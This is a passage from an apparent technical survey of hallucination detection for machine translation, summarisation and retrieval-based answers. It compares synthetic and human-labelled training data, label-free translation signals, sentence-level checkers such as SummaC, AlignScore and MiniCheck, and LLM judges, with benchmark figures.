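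FactCC, trained on crudely corrupted news text, had a balanced accuracy of 74.15% on 503 sentences written by real summarisers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on true sentences and on false ones, so guessing gives 50%. The same network scored only 51.51% when it was trained instead on a standard set of examples that humans had labelled for a different task, entailment.

To train a detector for Sinhala-to-English translation, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, corrupt English sentences in two ways. Rules swap names, change numbers, replace words with their opposites, and exchange subject and object, so that "The manager contacted the client" becomes "The client contacted the manager". A translation model also rewrites the English sentence with a lot of randomness.

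Rewriting again produces synonyms that are wrongly labelled as hallucinated. To reduce these errors, a spelling comparison counts a changed word as faithful if its similarity to a nearby word in the original is at least 0.80. Similarity is 2M / (a + b), where M is the number of matching characters and a and b are the lengths of the two words. "Colour" and "color" match on five characters, so their similarity is 10/11, or 0.91, and the changed word counts as faithful. "Stated" and "said" match on only three, so their similarity is 6/10, and "stated" is still labelled as hallucinated. The finished detector also tends to flag harmless synonyms in real translations.

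### Training data written by language models

An LLM can generate false examples that no rule would produce, but, as with HaluEval, the labels can be wrong. In *SmurfCat at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, Rykov, Shishkina and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six versions of Llama 2, three to generate correct translations, paraphrases or definitions and three to generate hallucinated ones. They trained each one on 132 to 211 labelled examples.

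Many of the "hallucinated" outputs were correct, and some of the "correct" ones contained hallucinations. More than 9,000 of the definitions began with "any" or "anything", and a detector could learn that pattern instead of the intended one. Rykov and colleagues filtered the data with an existing paraphrase scorer, which left 36,092 of 103,262 examples. They also tried GPT-4, but its correct paraphrases were too easy to recognise, and its data did not help. Fine-tuning a detector with the filtered Llama examples raised its accuracy from 0.76 to 0.80 on one test set but lowered it from 0.78 to 0.77 on another.

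In *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Bala, Abubakar and colleagues (2025) trained a detector for the Mu-SHROOM competition on 400 examples written by ChatGPT. The spans it marked as hallucinated barely overlapped with those marked by human annotators. On average, the characters marked by both made up 3.2% of the characters marked by either. Its confidence scores did better, with a correlation of 0.422 to the human labels. With so few training examples, it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from using synthetic data.

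PsiloQA, a 2025 dataset, gets a model to make its own mistakes by asking it questions without the passage needed to answer them. Belikova and Rykov call such data semi-natural. The errors are real, but they over-represent the kind a model makes when it lacks information.

### Why planted errors differ from natural ones

Goyal and Durrett tested whether detectors trained on artificial errors also catch real ones. They trained several detectors on two kinds of synthetic data, one made with FactCC's rules and the other from the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model, which is more likely than the best output to contain mistakes. The detectors scored over 90% on artificial errors that they had not seen in training. On real summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the best reached 76.7% balanced accuracy. On real summaries of BBC articles, all of them scored between 50.9% and 54.2%, close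 to the 50% expected from guessing.

One reason is that the planted errors were of the wrong kind. Goyal and Durrett sorted real errors by hand and found that 60% of those in a BART summariser's BBC summaries were extrinsic. FactCC's swaps take names from the article, so they cannot imitate a summary that mentions somebody the article does not. Errors in CNN and Daily Mail summaries were mostly intrinsic, but they often came from merging two sentences into one, which swapping names does not imitate either. One summary put two boys in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there.

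Zhou and colleagues' method can add outside content because BART generates new words to fill gaps in a sentence. Those words fit the surrounding sentence, whereas a translator's mistakes often come from misreading the source. For example, Zhou and colleagues' patent translator wrote that samples "pass the flow of people" where the Chinese meant a flow channel. BART would be unlikely to put "people" there, because the word makes no sense in the rest of the sentence.

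A separate experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how much this mismatch can hurt detection. They trained the same network to find wrong words in English-to-German translations, once on synthetic corruption and once on 13,442 translations with labels derived from human corrections. F1 on the wrong words was 0.371 with synthetic data and 0.508 with the human-derived labels, even though the synthetic training used an extra 50,000 sentences. The labels cover all translation errors, so the gap for hallucination alone could be larger or smaller.

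In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) compared detection methods, including Zhou and colleagues' detector, on natural German-to-English translations and concluded that earlier ones were largely inadequate. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Guerreiro and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly and leave out mistranslated names, which Zhou and colleagues' detector should flag.

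Planted errors can also leave traces that natural ones lack. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke trained a version of their detector without the Sinhala source. Even with no source to compare against, it reached an F1 of 0.622 on planted errors, because replaced words and clumsy rewriting often look odd in English. The full detector scored 0.841 and does use the source. It flagged 4.5% of faithful translations when they were paired with their own source, and all of them when they were paired with a different one. Some of its score may still come from traces that real errors would not leave. They also ran the detector on eight real translation systems, where it flagged between 51 and 433 of 1,485 translations, but nobody has labelled these, so its accuracy on natural errors is unknown.

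Natural and planted errors also differ in number. *OptArgus* (2026), which looks for hallucinations in mathematical models written by LLMs, notes that one natural output can contain several interacting errors, while a planted error is usually single and clean. The share of training examples that contain errors matters too. In PsiloQA it is 96%, and *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) found that a detector trained on PsiloQA flags far too much text where hallucinations are rare. The detector's F1 was 0.547 on the BBC summaries, where 47% of words are hallucinated, and 0.072 on RAGTruth's questions, where about 4% are.

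*HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of scientific peer reviews, provides the best evidence that a detector can be trained on planted errors alone. A detector trained only on errors that an LLM had planted in reviews for one conference found all 20 genuine errors in 1,161 reviews for another, but its false-positive rate was 22.1%. If each error was in a different review, the detector raised about 250 false alarms, and only about 7% of the reviews it flagged contained an error. Twenty errors are also too few to establish near-perfect recall, because a detector that finds 86% of errors would have about a 5% chance of finding all 20. The genuine errors were also made by reviewers, and may not resemble those of a text generator.

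*HalluPeer* also tested whether its detectors had only learned the style of the LLM that inserted the errors. When two other LLMs inserted them instead, F1 on the main task changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. The detectors are therefore unlikely to depend on one model's style, but all three LLMs worked from the same list of error types, so the test does not cover types missing from the list.

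Training on human labels does not solve the mismatch if the labelled text differs from the text being checked. Goyal and Durrett trained a detector on 2,000 human-labelled BBC summaries, and it reached 78.7% on other BBC summaries, far above the versions trained on synthetic data. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the best detector trained on these labels reached 55.9%, well below the 76.7% of one trained on data generated with FactCC's rules. Huang and Lane found a similar result on Zhou and colleagues' translations, where FAVA, a detector trained on planted errors, had an F1 of 0.411, slightly above the 0.398 and 0.382 of two detectors trained on RAGTruth's human labels.

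## How are hallucinated translations found without labels?

A labelled or corrupted training set helps only if its errors resemble the ones a system makes. Machine translation researchers have therefore also looked for signals that need no labelled errors. Some come from the translation system's computations, and others from a separate model that compares the source with the translation.

### Detached and repetitive translations

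In their German-to-English study, Guerreiro and colleagues count a translation as hallucinated only if it is detached from the source. They exclude mistranslated names because these are failed attempts to translate something in the source. They distinguish three types of hallucination. A fully detached translation has nothing to do with the source. For example, a sentence about opening the windows of a room and enjoying the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful". A strongly detached translation keeps a little of the source, as when a complaint about ticket prices in Stockholm became a description of a hotel "in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station". An oscillatory translation repeats words or phrases, as in "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia".

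All three are rare. Earlier studies reported rates of 0.2% to 2% on text similar to the training data. At 0.2%, annotators would have to read about 500 translations to find one hallucination.

### Provoking hallucinations

Early studies avoided the need for labels by making systems hallucinate on purpose. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, showed that many common designs were susceptible. According to the blog post *Hallucination*, which summarises the paper, the researchers inserted one extra token into a sentence that the system had translated well. They counted the new translation as a hallucination if it shared almost no words with the old one. They could produce hallucinations for 73% of sentences in a German-English test set when the system always chose the most likely next token, and for 48% when it compared several candidate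 translations.

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, linked this fragility to memorisation. They trained ten systems on random parts of the same data and measured how memorised each sentence was by how much better the systems that had trained on it translated it than those that had not. They then put common words, one at a time, in front of the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 others. The systems hallucinated on 51 of the memorised sentences and one of the others. When the researchers instead measured memorisation by exact matches with the correct translation, the systems hallucinated on 8 memorised sentences and 4 others.

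They also added 21,000 wrong sentence pairs to 160,000 training pairs. When the same 21 sources appeared with many different translations, 16 of their 21 outputs were repetitive. When many sources shared a few wrong translations, 8 of 21 outputs copied a training sentence exactly. These patterns suggested that hallucinations could be found automatically by looking for phrases that repeat more often than any phrase in the source, and for identical translations of different sources.

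Neither rule works well on natural hallucinations. To test them, Guerreiro and colleagues ran a standard translation system on about 1.3 million sentences and used various detection methods to pick 3,415 suspicious translations. Professional translators labelled these and found that 294 were hallucinations and 60% were correct. The repetition rule raised no false alarms but found only 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations. The rule about identical translations flagged 47 outputs, of which 10 were hallucinations and 18 were correct.

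This collection became the standard test for the signals below. It probably overstates how well detectors work somewhat, because a hallucination that no selection method flagged as unusual was unlikely to be included.

### The system's own confidence

The cheapest signal is the average log-probability of the tokens in the translation:

score = (1/n) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)]

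The score is the average natural log of the translation's token probabilities, and a low score suggests hallucination. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 score −0.20, and four with 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 score −1.11. Dividing by the number of tokens stops long translations from scoring low just because they are long. The translation system already computes these probabilities, so the score takes almost no extra computation.

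Guerreiro and colleagues compared ways of detecting hallucinated translations. One was to flag translations to which the translation model had assigned a low probability, and no other method that works without a correct translation did better. Most of the translations flagged by Zhou and colleagues' trained token detector were correct. COMET-QE, a model that estimates translation quality, missed almost all the hallucinations that were fully detached from the source text.

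### How much of a translation comes from the source

A translation may be detached from its source if the source contributes little to the choice of tokens compared with the words already written. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) introduced ALTI+, a method for estimating these contributions.

In each attention step, the network computes a token's new vector as a sum of parts, one for each token that feeds into it, plus a constant. ALTI+ treats a part as important if it is close to the total. If v is the new vector and vⱼ is the part from token j, the method computes

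sⱼ = max(0, ‖v‖ − ‖v − vⱼ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Token j's contribution is sⱼ divided by the sum of s over all tokens. Suppose v is (4, 2), made up of (3, 2) from a source token and (1, 0) from an earlier output token. Then ‖v‖ is 6 and the two distances are 1 and 5, so the scores are 5 and 1. The source token contributes 5/6, or 83%.

Since information passes through many layers, ALTI+ multiplies the contributions along each path from an input token to the prediction, then adds up the paths. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) uses it as a detector by summing the contributions of all source tokens and averaging the sums over the tokens in the translation.

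### Unusual attention patterns

Translation systems with a separate source encoder also assign an attention weight to every source token at each step. In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) averaged these weights over the whole translation to get each source token's share of attention, then measured how far this pattern was from a normal one.

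One version treats perfectly even attention across the source tokens as normal and measures how far a translation's attention is from it. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. If four source tokens receive shares of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80, their differences from 0.25 add up to 1.10, so the distance is 0.55. A high distance means attention is concentrated on a few tokens, often uninformative ones such as the final full stop.

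The other version uses attention patterns from 250,000 translations that scored highly on an automatic measure. For each new translation, the detector selects up to 1,000 of these translations with similar lengths and computes the optimal-transport distance to each one's pattern. This distance is the least work needed to turn one pattern into the other, where work is the amount of attention moved times how far it moves. The score is the average of the four smallest distances, so a translation looks normal if it resembles just a few good ones. A combined detector uses the distance from a uniform attention pattern when that distance is extreme, and the distance from good translations otherwise.

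### Comparing meanings across languages

A multilingual sentence encoder maps sentences with the same meaning in different languages to similar vectors. The detector encodes the source as u and the translation as v, and computes the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u| |v|). A low value suggests hallucination. LaBSE, the encoder that worked best on the German-English collection, was trained on billions of sentences to pick a sentence's true translation from a set that includes wrong ones.

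Dale and colleagues also tried a multilingual entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. They multiplied the probability that the translation follows from the source by the probability that the source follows from the translation. Checking both directions also flags translations that leave out much of the source.

### Which signal finds which type

The table gives the AUROC values that Guerreiro and colleagues measured on the German-English collection. CometKiwi, a newer quality estimator, is not label-free because it was trained on over a million human ratings.

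| Signal | All types | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.834 | 0.956 | 0.802 | 0.711 |
| Attention: distance from even | 0.804 | 0.964 | 0.722 | 0.698 |
| Attention: distance from good translations | 0.842 | 0.882 | 0.776 | 0.878 |
| Attention: combined | 0.872 | 0.966 | 0.789 | 0.857 |
| Sentence similarity (LaBSE) | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.897 | 0.846 |
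| CometKiwi | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.930 |

Most signals detect fully detached translations easily. Source contribution had an AUROC of 0.987 on them in Dale and colleagues' tests, but only 0.849 on all types of hallucination together. Averaging over the whole translation probably hides the problem when only part of it is detached. LaBSE is weaker on repetition, perhaps because repeating a phrase doesn't change a sentence's overall meaning much.

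Even the best of these signals raises many false alarms. To catch 90% of the hallucinations in the collection, a detector based on LaBSE would have to flag about 1,120 of the 3,415 translations, and only 26% of those would be hallucinated. With source contribution, only 12.5% would be, barely more than the 9.5% from flagging everything. Precision is much better for fully detached hallucinations alone, at 70% for LaBSE, 67% for source contribution and 31% for log-probability. These percentages would not apply to everyday use, where hallucinations are much rarer but correct translations look less suspicious than the ones in this collection.

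False alarms matter less if flagged sentences are just translated again. Guerreiro and colleagues did this for 200 translations flagged by log-probability, generating ten alternatives for each and keeping the one with the highest COMET-QE score. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and almost all the translations that were already correct stayed correct.

### Eighteen translation directions

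All these results come from one language pair and one system. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) tested the same signals on a multilingual system, NLLB-200, in 18 translation directions. They paired English with five languages that have plenty of training data, such as German and Chinese, and three that have little (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba). They also tested translation between Spanish and Yoruba in both directions. Professional translators labelled 144 to 197 translations per direction, marking which words were hallucinated and how severe the hallucination was.

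The detectors ranked differently this time, with log-probability scoring 0.79 on average over all translation directions, LaBSE 0.78, source contribution 0.74 and the entailment model 0.67. Each score is the share of translation pairs that a detector ranks correctly by severity, so random guessing would still score 0.5.

The combined attention detector scored 0.53. Dale and colleagues probably reproduced the method correctly, because they came within 0.02 of the original results on the original data. They found that about 75% of the attention in most parts of NLLB's last layer went to the end-of-sentence token, but ignoring that token did not help. A likely reason for the low score is that attention weights are a poor measure of influence. Ferrando and colleagues found that high attention to uninformative source tokens lets information from the earlier output pass through, which can happen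 in good translations.

The best signal averaged 0.89 on the well-resourced languages and 0.79 on the others. The entailment model fell to near chance on the less-resourced languages, and most other external models also did much worse there, probably because they had been trained on too little text in those languages. Log-probability and source contribution held up better. BLASER 2.0-QE, a massively multilingual encoder further trained to predict similarity of meaning, was an exception among the external models. It matched the best signals on well-resourced languages and beat them on the rest.

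*HalOmi* also gives a reason to distrust tests on provoked hallucinations. Dale and colleagues made NLLB hallucinate by scaling source information down to 30% of its normal strength. Source contribution scored 0.83 on the resulting translations and log-probability scored 0.72, whereas log-probability scored higher on natural translations. The reversal is unsurprising because the intervention directly reduces what source contribution measures.

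### A single wrong name

These signals are poorly suited to finding one wrong word in an otherwise good translation. If a translation has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its average log-probability is −0.11. If one of those tokens is instead a wrong name with a probability of 0.1, the average falls to −0.22. In *HalOmi*, a correct English-to-Spanish translation about Wikipedia scores −0.74, and "Kemet", correctly left as "Kemet", scores −2.76. A threshold low enough to accept those two would also accept the translation with the wrong name.

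Sentence similarity has the same weakness. One source sentence in *HalOmi* describes Newt Gingrich as a former Speaker of the House, and the Spanish translation adds "de Representantes" ("of Representatives"), which the annotators marked as hallucinated. LaBSE scores this translation 0.96, slightly above the 0.95 for the correct translation about Wikipedia. The addition is true and harmless, like Juncker's title, but nothing in the method suggests a false addition of the same size would score much lower.

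Scoring each word separately avoids the averaging. Dale and colleagues found that source contribution worked better than log-probability for individual words, and that combining them worked better still. They also tried taking a word's log-probability given the source and subtracting its log-probability given a blank source. A small difference suggests that the system produced the word because it usually follows the preceding words, not because of the source. *Grounding or Guessing?* (2025) applies a similar idea to sign language by removing the video and measuring how much the direction of each word's hidden state changes. But if the system misreads a name in the source, the wrong name it produces can still depend heavily on the source, and then neither source contribution nor removing the source will reveal the error.

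Obeysekara and Jayatilleke combine log-probability and LaBSE with their trained token detector. In principle this covers both detached sentences and single wrong words.

### Translation by large language models

The systems in the studies from 2018 to 2023 were built only to translate, and LLMs make different errors. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) cites earlier work on 100 translation directions that found LLM hallucinations were mostly output in the wrong language, extra text and failed attempts to translate. It points out that the extra text is often only partly detached from the source, which makes it harder to detect than repetition. Strongly detached translations were already the hardest type, after oscillatory ones, for log-probability and LaBSE to separate from the rest.

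*Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) counts any failure to follow the translation instruction as a hallucination, including text left in the source language. It uses an LLM judge to look for untranslated text and needless repetition. Sentence similarity cannot detect when an LLM has copied the source, because identical sentences have a cosine similarity of 1. ALTI+ and the attention detector do not apply directly, because they require a separate source encoder, which most LLMs lack.

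Hallucinated translations are rare enough that collecting them is expensive. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) used LLMs to translate huge amounts of English text and a detector to find the hallucinations. Training the models to prefer better translations reduced the hallucination rate by an average of 96%, and by 89% in three languages that were not in the training data. The method needs a detector that supports the languages involved and a suitable threshold. Any type of hallucination the detector misses will also be missing from the examples the model is trained to avoid.

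## How is an output checked against its source?

A translation should contain everything in its source, so a detector can compare the whole translation with the whole source. A summary or an answer built on retrieved passages uses only a small part of a much longer source, so a detector has to find the relevant part and decide whether it supports the output.

### SummaC: scoring pairs of sentences

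Early attempts to check summaries with entailment models, which estimate whether one text supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open, did little better than guessing. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) attributed this to the length of the input, because entailment models mostly learn from pairs of single sentences. In one of their examples, the model gave a probability of 0.91 that an article supported a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the third sentence.

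SummaC splits the source and the summary into sentences and scores how well each source sentence supports each summary sentence. It then averages the highest score for each summary sentence, and a low average suggests hallucination. In one example, the highest scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67.

Suppose an article says "Ana Ruiz joined the clinic in 2015. She left four years later. The clinic treats about 200 patients a week." A summary of it has two sentences. The scores below are invented.

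| Source sentence | "The clinic sees some 200 patients weekly" | "Ruiz left in 2019" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz joined the clinic in 2015 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| She left four years later | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| The clinic treats about 200 patients a week | 0.96 | 0.01 |

The best scores are 0.96 and 0.10, so the summary gets their average, 0.53. "Ruiz left in 2019" is correct, but it follows only from the first two source sentences together, and the model never receives both at once. "Ruiz left in 2021" would probably score about the same, so the method cannot distinguish a sound inference from an error.

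Scoring blocks of two neighbouring sentences would fix this case, but not one where the two facts are paragraphs apart. How much splitting helps also depends on the entailment model. One model's balanced accuracy rose from 56.4% on whole texts to 70.3% on sentence pairs. Another model, which had also been trained on a fact-checking dataset, scored 72.1% either way, and slightly higher, 73.1%, when each summary sentence was compared with the whole article.

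Averaging can also hide an error. If nine sentences score 0.98 and a tenth scores 0.02, the summary still gets 0.88. A second version of SummaC still averages over the summary's sentences, but it calculates each sentence's score from all of its scores against the source instead of only the best one, using weights learned from 10,000 of FactCC's rule-corrupted examples. This raised average balanced accuracy on six sets of summaries from 72.1% to 74.4%, compared with 62.8% for FactCC.

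### Asking questions about a summary

In QAGS and FEQA, both from 2020, one model generates questions from a summary, and another answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. Different answers suggest an error. For the summary about "Zac Goldwin's bid to become Labour's candidate", one question might be "Which party's candidate did he want to be?" The answer is "Labour" from the summary and "Conservative" from the article, so the check also shows which detail is wrong.

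Each step can fail. The question may be unclear, the answering model may misread the article, and comparing answers by shared words would treat "Tory" and "Conservative" as different. On Laban and colleagues' six datasets, FEQA had a balanced accuracy of 58.7%. QuestEval, which generates questions from the source as well as the summary, reached 69.4%. FEQA processed 34 articles a minute and QuestEval 23, compared with about 430 for SummaC on the same hardware.

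### AlignScore and MiniCheck

Later checkers were trained directly on the task. AlignScore, from 2023, is a RoBERTa network trained on 4.7 million pairs of texts. The pairs came from more than 30 datasets built for seven kinds of task, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase, according to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024). AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, which would fit the whole Ruiz article in one chunk. It scores each output sentence against every chunk, keeps the sentence's highest score, and averages those scores.

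Much of that training data did not help. Some of the model-generated "wrong" answers matched the right ones. Wang and colleagues removed these and other poor examples, added others with altered names and numbers, and trained a different network on about a tenth as much data. Average AUROC over four benchmarks rose from 0.796 to 0.831.

*MiniCheck* (2024) creates training data for claims that need support from several source sentences. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined, and then a document containing all of these sentences. Leaving one sentence out produces a similar document that no longer supports the claim. In the Ruiz example, one document would give both the year she joined and the length of her stay, and the other only one of these. A second method starts from real articles and deletes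 sentences one at a time, checking which facts still have support.

The researchers combined 14,000 synthetic examples with 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. They checked 80 of the synthetic examples by hand and found about one label in five wrong. The synthetic data still helped the best model, whose average balanced accuracy fell from 74.7% to 59.9% without it.

Those averages come from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that the same researchers assembled from ten human-labelled datasets. Each example pairs a claim with a document. Most of the claims come from recent generators, and none contains a planted error. MiniCheck, with 770 million parameters, came close to GPT-4's 75.3%, and checking the full test set cost $0.24 instead of $107. Splitting each claim into smaller facts before checking it raised GPT-4's average by only 0.3 points and doubled its cost, and it lowered MiniCheck's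 average by 1.4 points.

### Progress on LLM-AggreFact since 2024

LLM-AggreFact's public ranking, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, has since added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth. The last column below averages only the original ten, to keep old and new results comparable. The figures for the larger MiniCheck come from *HalluGuard* (2025), and the newest figures come from *GauntletScore* (2026).

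| Checker | CNN news summaries | Wikipedia claims | Answers to experts' questions | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, first version | 51.1% | 62.8% | 55.2% | 67.9% |
| AlignScore | 52.4% | 66.0% | 58.3% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 66.7% | 80.4% | 59.2% | 75.3% |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 69.9% | 72.2% | 59.0% | 74.7% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 65.5% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 76.8% |
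| GauntletScore | 76.5% | 81.9% | 60.0% | 78.7% |

Checkers have improved by only 3.4 points since GPT-4's 2024 result, and hardly at all on the answers to experts' questions. Neither larger models nor better training data helped much on those answers, so the limit may lie in the labels or the evidence documents rather than in the checkers.

Small checkers have improved more than their average scores indicate. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It averages 78.1% across all eleven datasets, against 79.5% for GauntletScore and 77.4% for the larger MiniCheck. A version trained without the reasoning scored 57.5%. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the reasoning model scored 64.7%, while MiniCheck scored 50.0%, no better than guessing.

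FaithBench, a 2025 benchmark, is much harder. Its summaries, written by ten LLMs, were chosen because popular detectors disagreed about them, and most of its annotators were specialists in hallucination detection. The best detector had a balanced accuracy of 62%. This figure applies to difficult cases and would underestimate accuracy on ordinary summaries.

### Marking the unsupported words

The checkers above judge a whole sentence or claim. Kovács and Recski (2025) trained *LettuceDetect* on RAGTruth's human-marked answers to find the specific words that are unsupported. It takes the retrieved passages, the question and the answer as input, estimates the probability that each answer token is hallucinated, and joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a span. For example, one RAGTruth answer about quartiles has "highest 75%" where the passage has "lowest 75% (or highest 25%)", so the detector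 should mark "highest 75%".

LettuceDetect's design is close to that of Zhou and colleagues, but it is trained on human labels instead of synthetic ones and accepts much longer input. Its limit is 4,096 tokens, and the longest RAGTruth example has 2,632, so it never has to cut a source from that dataset. The model has 396 million parameters and can check 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor.

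Its F1 is 0.792 for whole responses but 0.589 for spans, measured by overlapping characters. It finds about 54% of the hallucinated text overall but only 35% in news summaries. A prompted GPT-4-turbo had a span F1 of 0.283. Span scores are hard to compare across benchmarks because, as Belikova and Rykov show, the same prediction can score from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the benchmark marks characters, words, entities or sentences.

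RAGTruth's labels are another problem. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that the original annotators missed many hallucinated spans, and tests on 408 examples with more complete labels. A detector trained on the original labels may have learned to miss the same errors, and some of its apparent false alarms may be real hallucinations. Later versions of LettuceDetect cover seven languages, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) adds Danish and Icelandic, using errors written by a language model as training data.

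### LLM judges that see the source

The simplest check is to give an LLM the source and the output and ask whether the source supports the output. Early LLM judges flagged far too many outputs. In Kovács and Recski's comparison, GPT-4-turbo caught 90.6% of the hallucinated answers to RAGTruth's questions, but only 33.2% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. With a carefully written prompt, Chen and colleagues got 48.2% precision and 85.6% recall from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On TRIVIA+, the same plain judge did as well as the trained detectors.

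*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) tested several judges on RAGTruth's three tasks, and the results favour training. The table gives the judges' F1 scores for whole responses, with Kovács and Recski's results for LettuceDetect added.

| Detector | Questions | News summaries | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted only | 0.439 | 0.411 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted only | 0.600 | 0.573 | 0.862 |
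| LettuceDetect | 0.702 | 0.597 | 0.885 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on RAGTruth | 0.714 | 0.716 | 0.910 |

Training raised a small open model from well below GPT-5.4-mini to well above it. Parchiev and colleagues also report that their trained judge was far better than smaller networks of the kind LettuceDetect uses. But their version of that network scored only 0.489 on the questions, while LettuceDetect, built on the same network, scored 0.702. The larger judge's real advantage therefore seems to be mainly on summaries. Unlike the prompted judges, both trained detectors have also learned RAGTruth's conventions, such as counting "no" for an empty field as a hallucination.

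Judges also find it harder to identify the exact words that are hallucinated. On PsiloQA, the trained Qwen3-4B had a character-level F1 of 0.748 and GPT-5.4-mini had 0.724. About half the text in that test appears to be hallucinated, so flagging every character would score roughly 0.68.

Stronger judges still disagree with human labels fairly often. In *TPA* (2025), Claude Opus 4.6 judged 450 RAGTruth responses and matched the human verdict on 82% of them, with a kappa of 0.64. Some of those disagreements are probably the annotators' mistakes, since RAGTruth's annotators missed some errors.

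A judge with this level of accuracy can still be useful. Parchiev and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to judge the answers of a chatbot that answers from stored conversations. When they withheld 20% of the answers, the share of unfaithful answers fell from 20.2% to 12.1%.

### How well the methods agree with people

Checkers often disagree about the same output. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared six sets of metrics on four datasets and 37 language models. The metrics included word overlap, a question-based check and GPT-4 as a judge. Two of the datasets, BEGIN and HaluEval, already had labels, so the researchers could measure how well the metrics agreed with them.

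Most metrics did well on some data and badly on the rest. Critic, an entailment-based classifier trained on dialogue, scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on BEGIN's conversations but 0.49 and 0.53 on HaluEval, about the same as guessing. GPT-4 was the most consistent, with scores between 0.66 and 0.84.

The "mirage" in the subtitle refers to a case where two weak metrics looked good. On two parts of BEGIN, a consistency scorer and a similarity measure agreed on over 80% of their correct verdicts. Both had labelled every response as hallucinated, which was correct for most of them.

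Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 agrees best with human judgements, averaging 0.74 against 0.72 for a combination of metrics. This ranking is less certain than it appears because the figures for GPT-4 and Critic are F1 scores, while those for the other metrics are areas under a precision-recall curve, and the two scales are not comparable. The study also treats HaluEval's labels as human judgements, although ChatGPT was prompted to write most of the false answers.

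The metrics disagree whether or not that ranking holds, and their disagreement affects conclusions about generators. When GPT-4 was the judge, larger models did significantly better on both datasets tested, but several other metrics showed no significant effect of size on one dataset or the other. Some Gemma models often declined to answer, which earned them low scores from the similarity measure but high scores from GPT-4 and Critic.

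### Where source checks fail

Long sources reduce accuracy even for LLM judges. On TRIVIA+, the plain judge's F1 was 0.712 for sources under 1,000 characters and 0.621 for those over 5,000 (about two pages). The fine-tuned Mistral-7B's F1 fell from 0.725 to 0.504. F1 also depends on how common hallucinations are, so part of the drop could reflect a different share of hallucinated answers among the longer sources. *GauntletScore* reports its largest gains on the longest documents, so better detector design can probably recover some of the loss.

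Splitting a long source into chunks avoids the length problem but brings back the problem in the Ruiz example. *MiniCheck* discusses a transcript in which one speaker says that airlines cannot control weather or labour problems, and another agrees about the weather but not about labour. A summary saying that "experts disagree" about both is half wrong, but a checker needs both remarks to detect the error. When there are several documents, MiniCheck accepts a claim only if a single document supports all of it. The datasets in LLM-AggreFact do not require combining evidence from different documents, so a high average score on them does not show that a checker can do this.

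Using only the score of the best-supporting source sentence also ignores corrections. Suppose an article reports that a mayor will resign and later that she has changed her mind. "The mayor will resign" matches the first sentence almost perfectly, so SummaC's first version would accept it regardless of the second sentence's score.

Small changes to names and numbers can make a trained checker reject a supported claim or accept an incorrect one. Wang and colleagues gave AlignScore a text saying that some mountains reach about 2,000 feet. A matching claim scored 0.98, but the same claim with "2000" in place of "2,000" scored 0.02. When they misspelled Archduchess Marie Louise as "Mari Louze" in another claim, it still scored 0.97. Their retrained model gave the "2000" claim 0.86 and the misspelled one 0.44.

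Negation is harder to assess. Adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning but keeps nearly all its words, so a score based on word overlap will barely change. Entailment models are trained on examples of contradiction and should do better. But Laban and colleagues and the LLM-AggreFact results both report accuracy by dataset, so an average of 75% or 79% could hide poor performance on negated sentences.

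Other problems come from the choice of evidence. A source check correctly flags Juncker's first name and title as additions, but an editor may be happy to keep them. FaithBench allows for such cases by letting annotators label an addition "benign", "questionable" or "unwanted", as Belikova and Rykov describe. If a detector has only two outcomes, its false-alarm rate depends on whether benign additions count as hallucinations.

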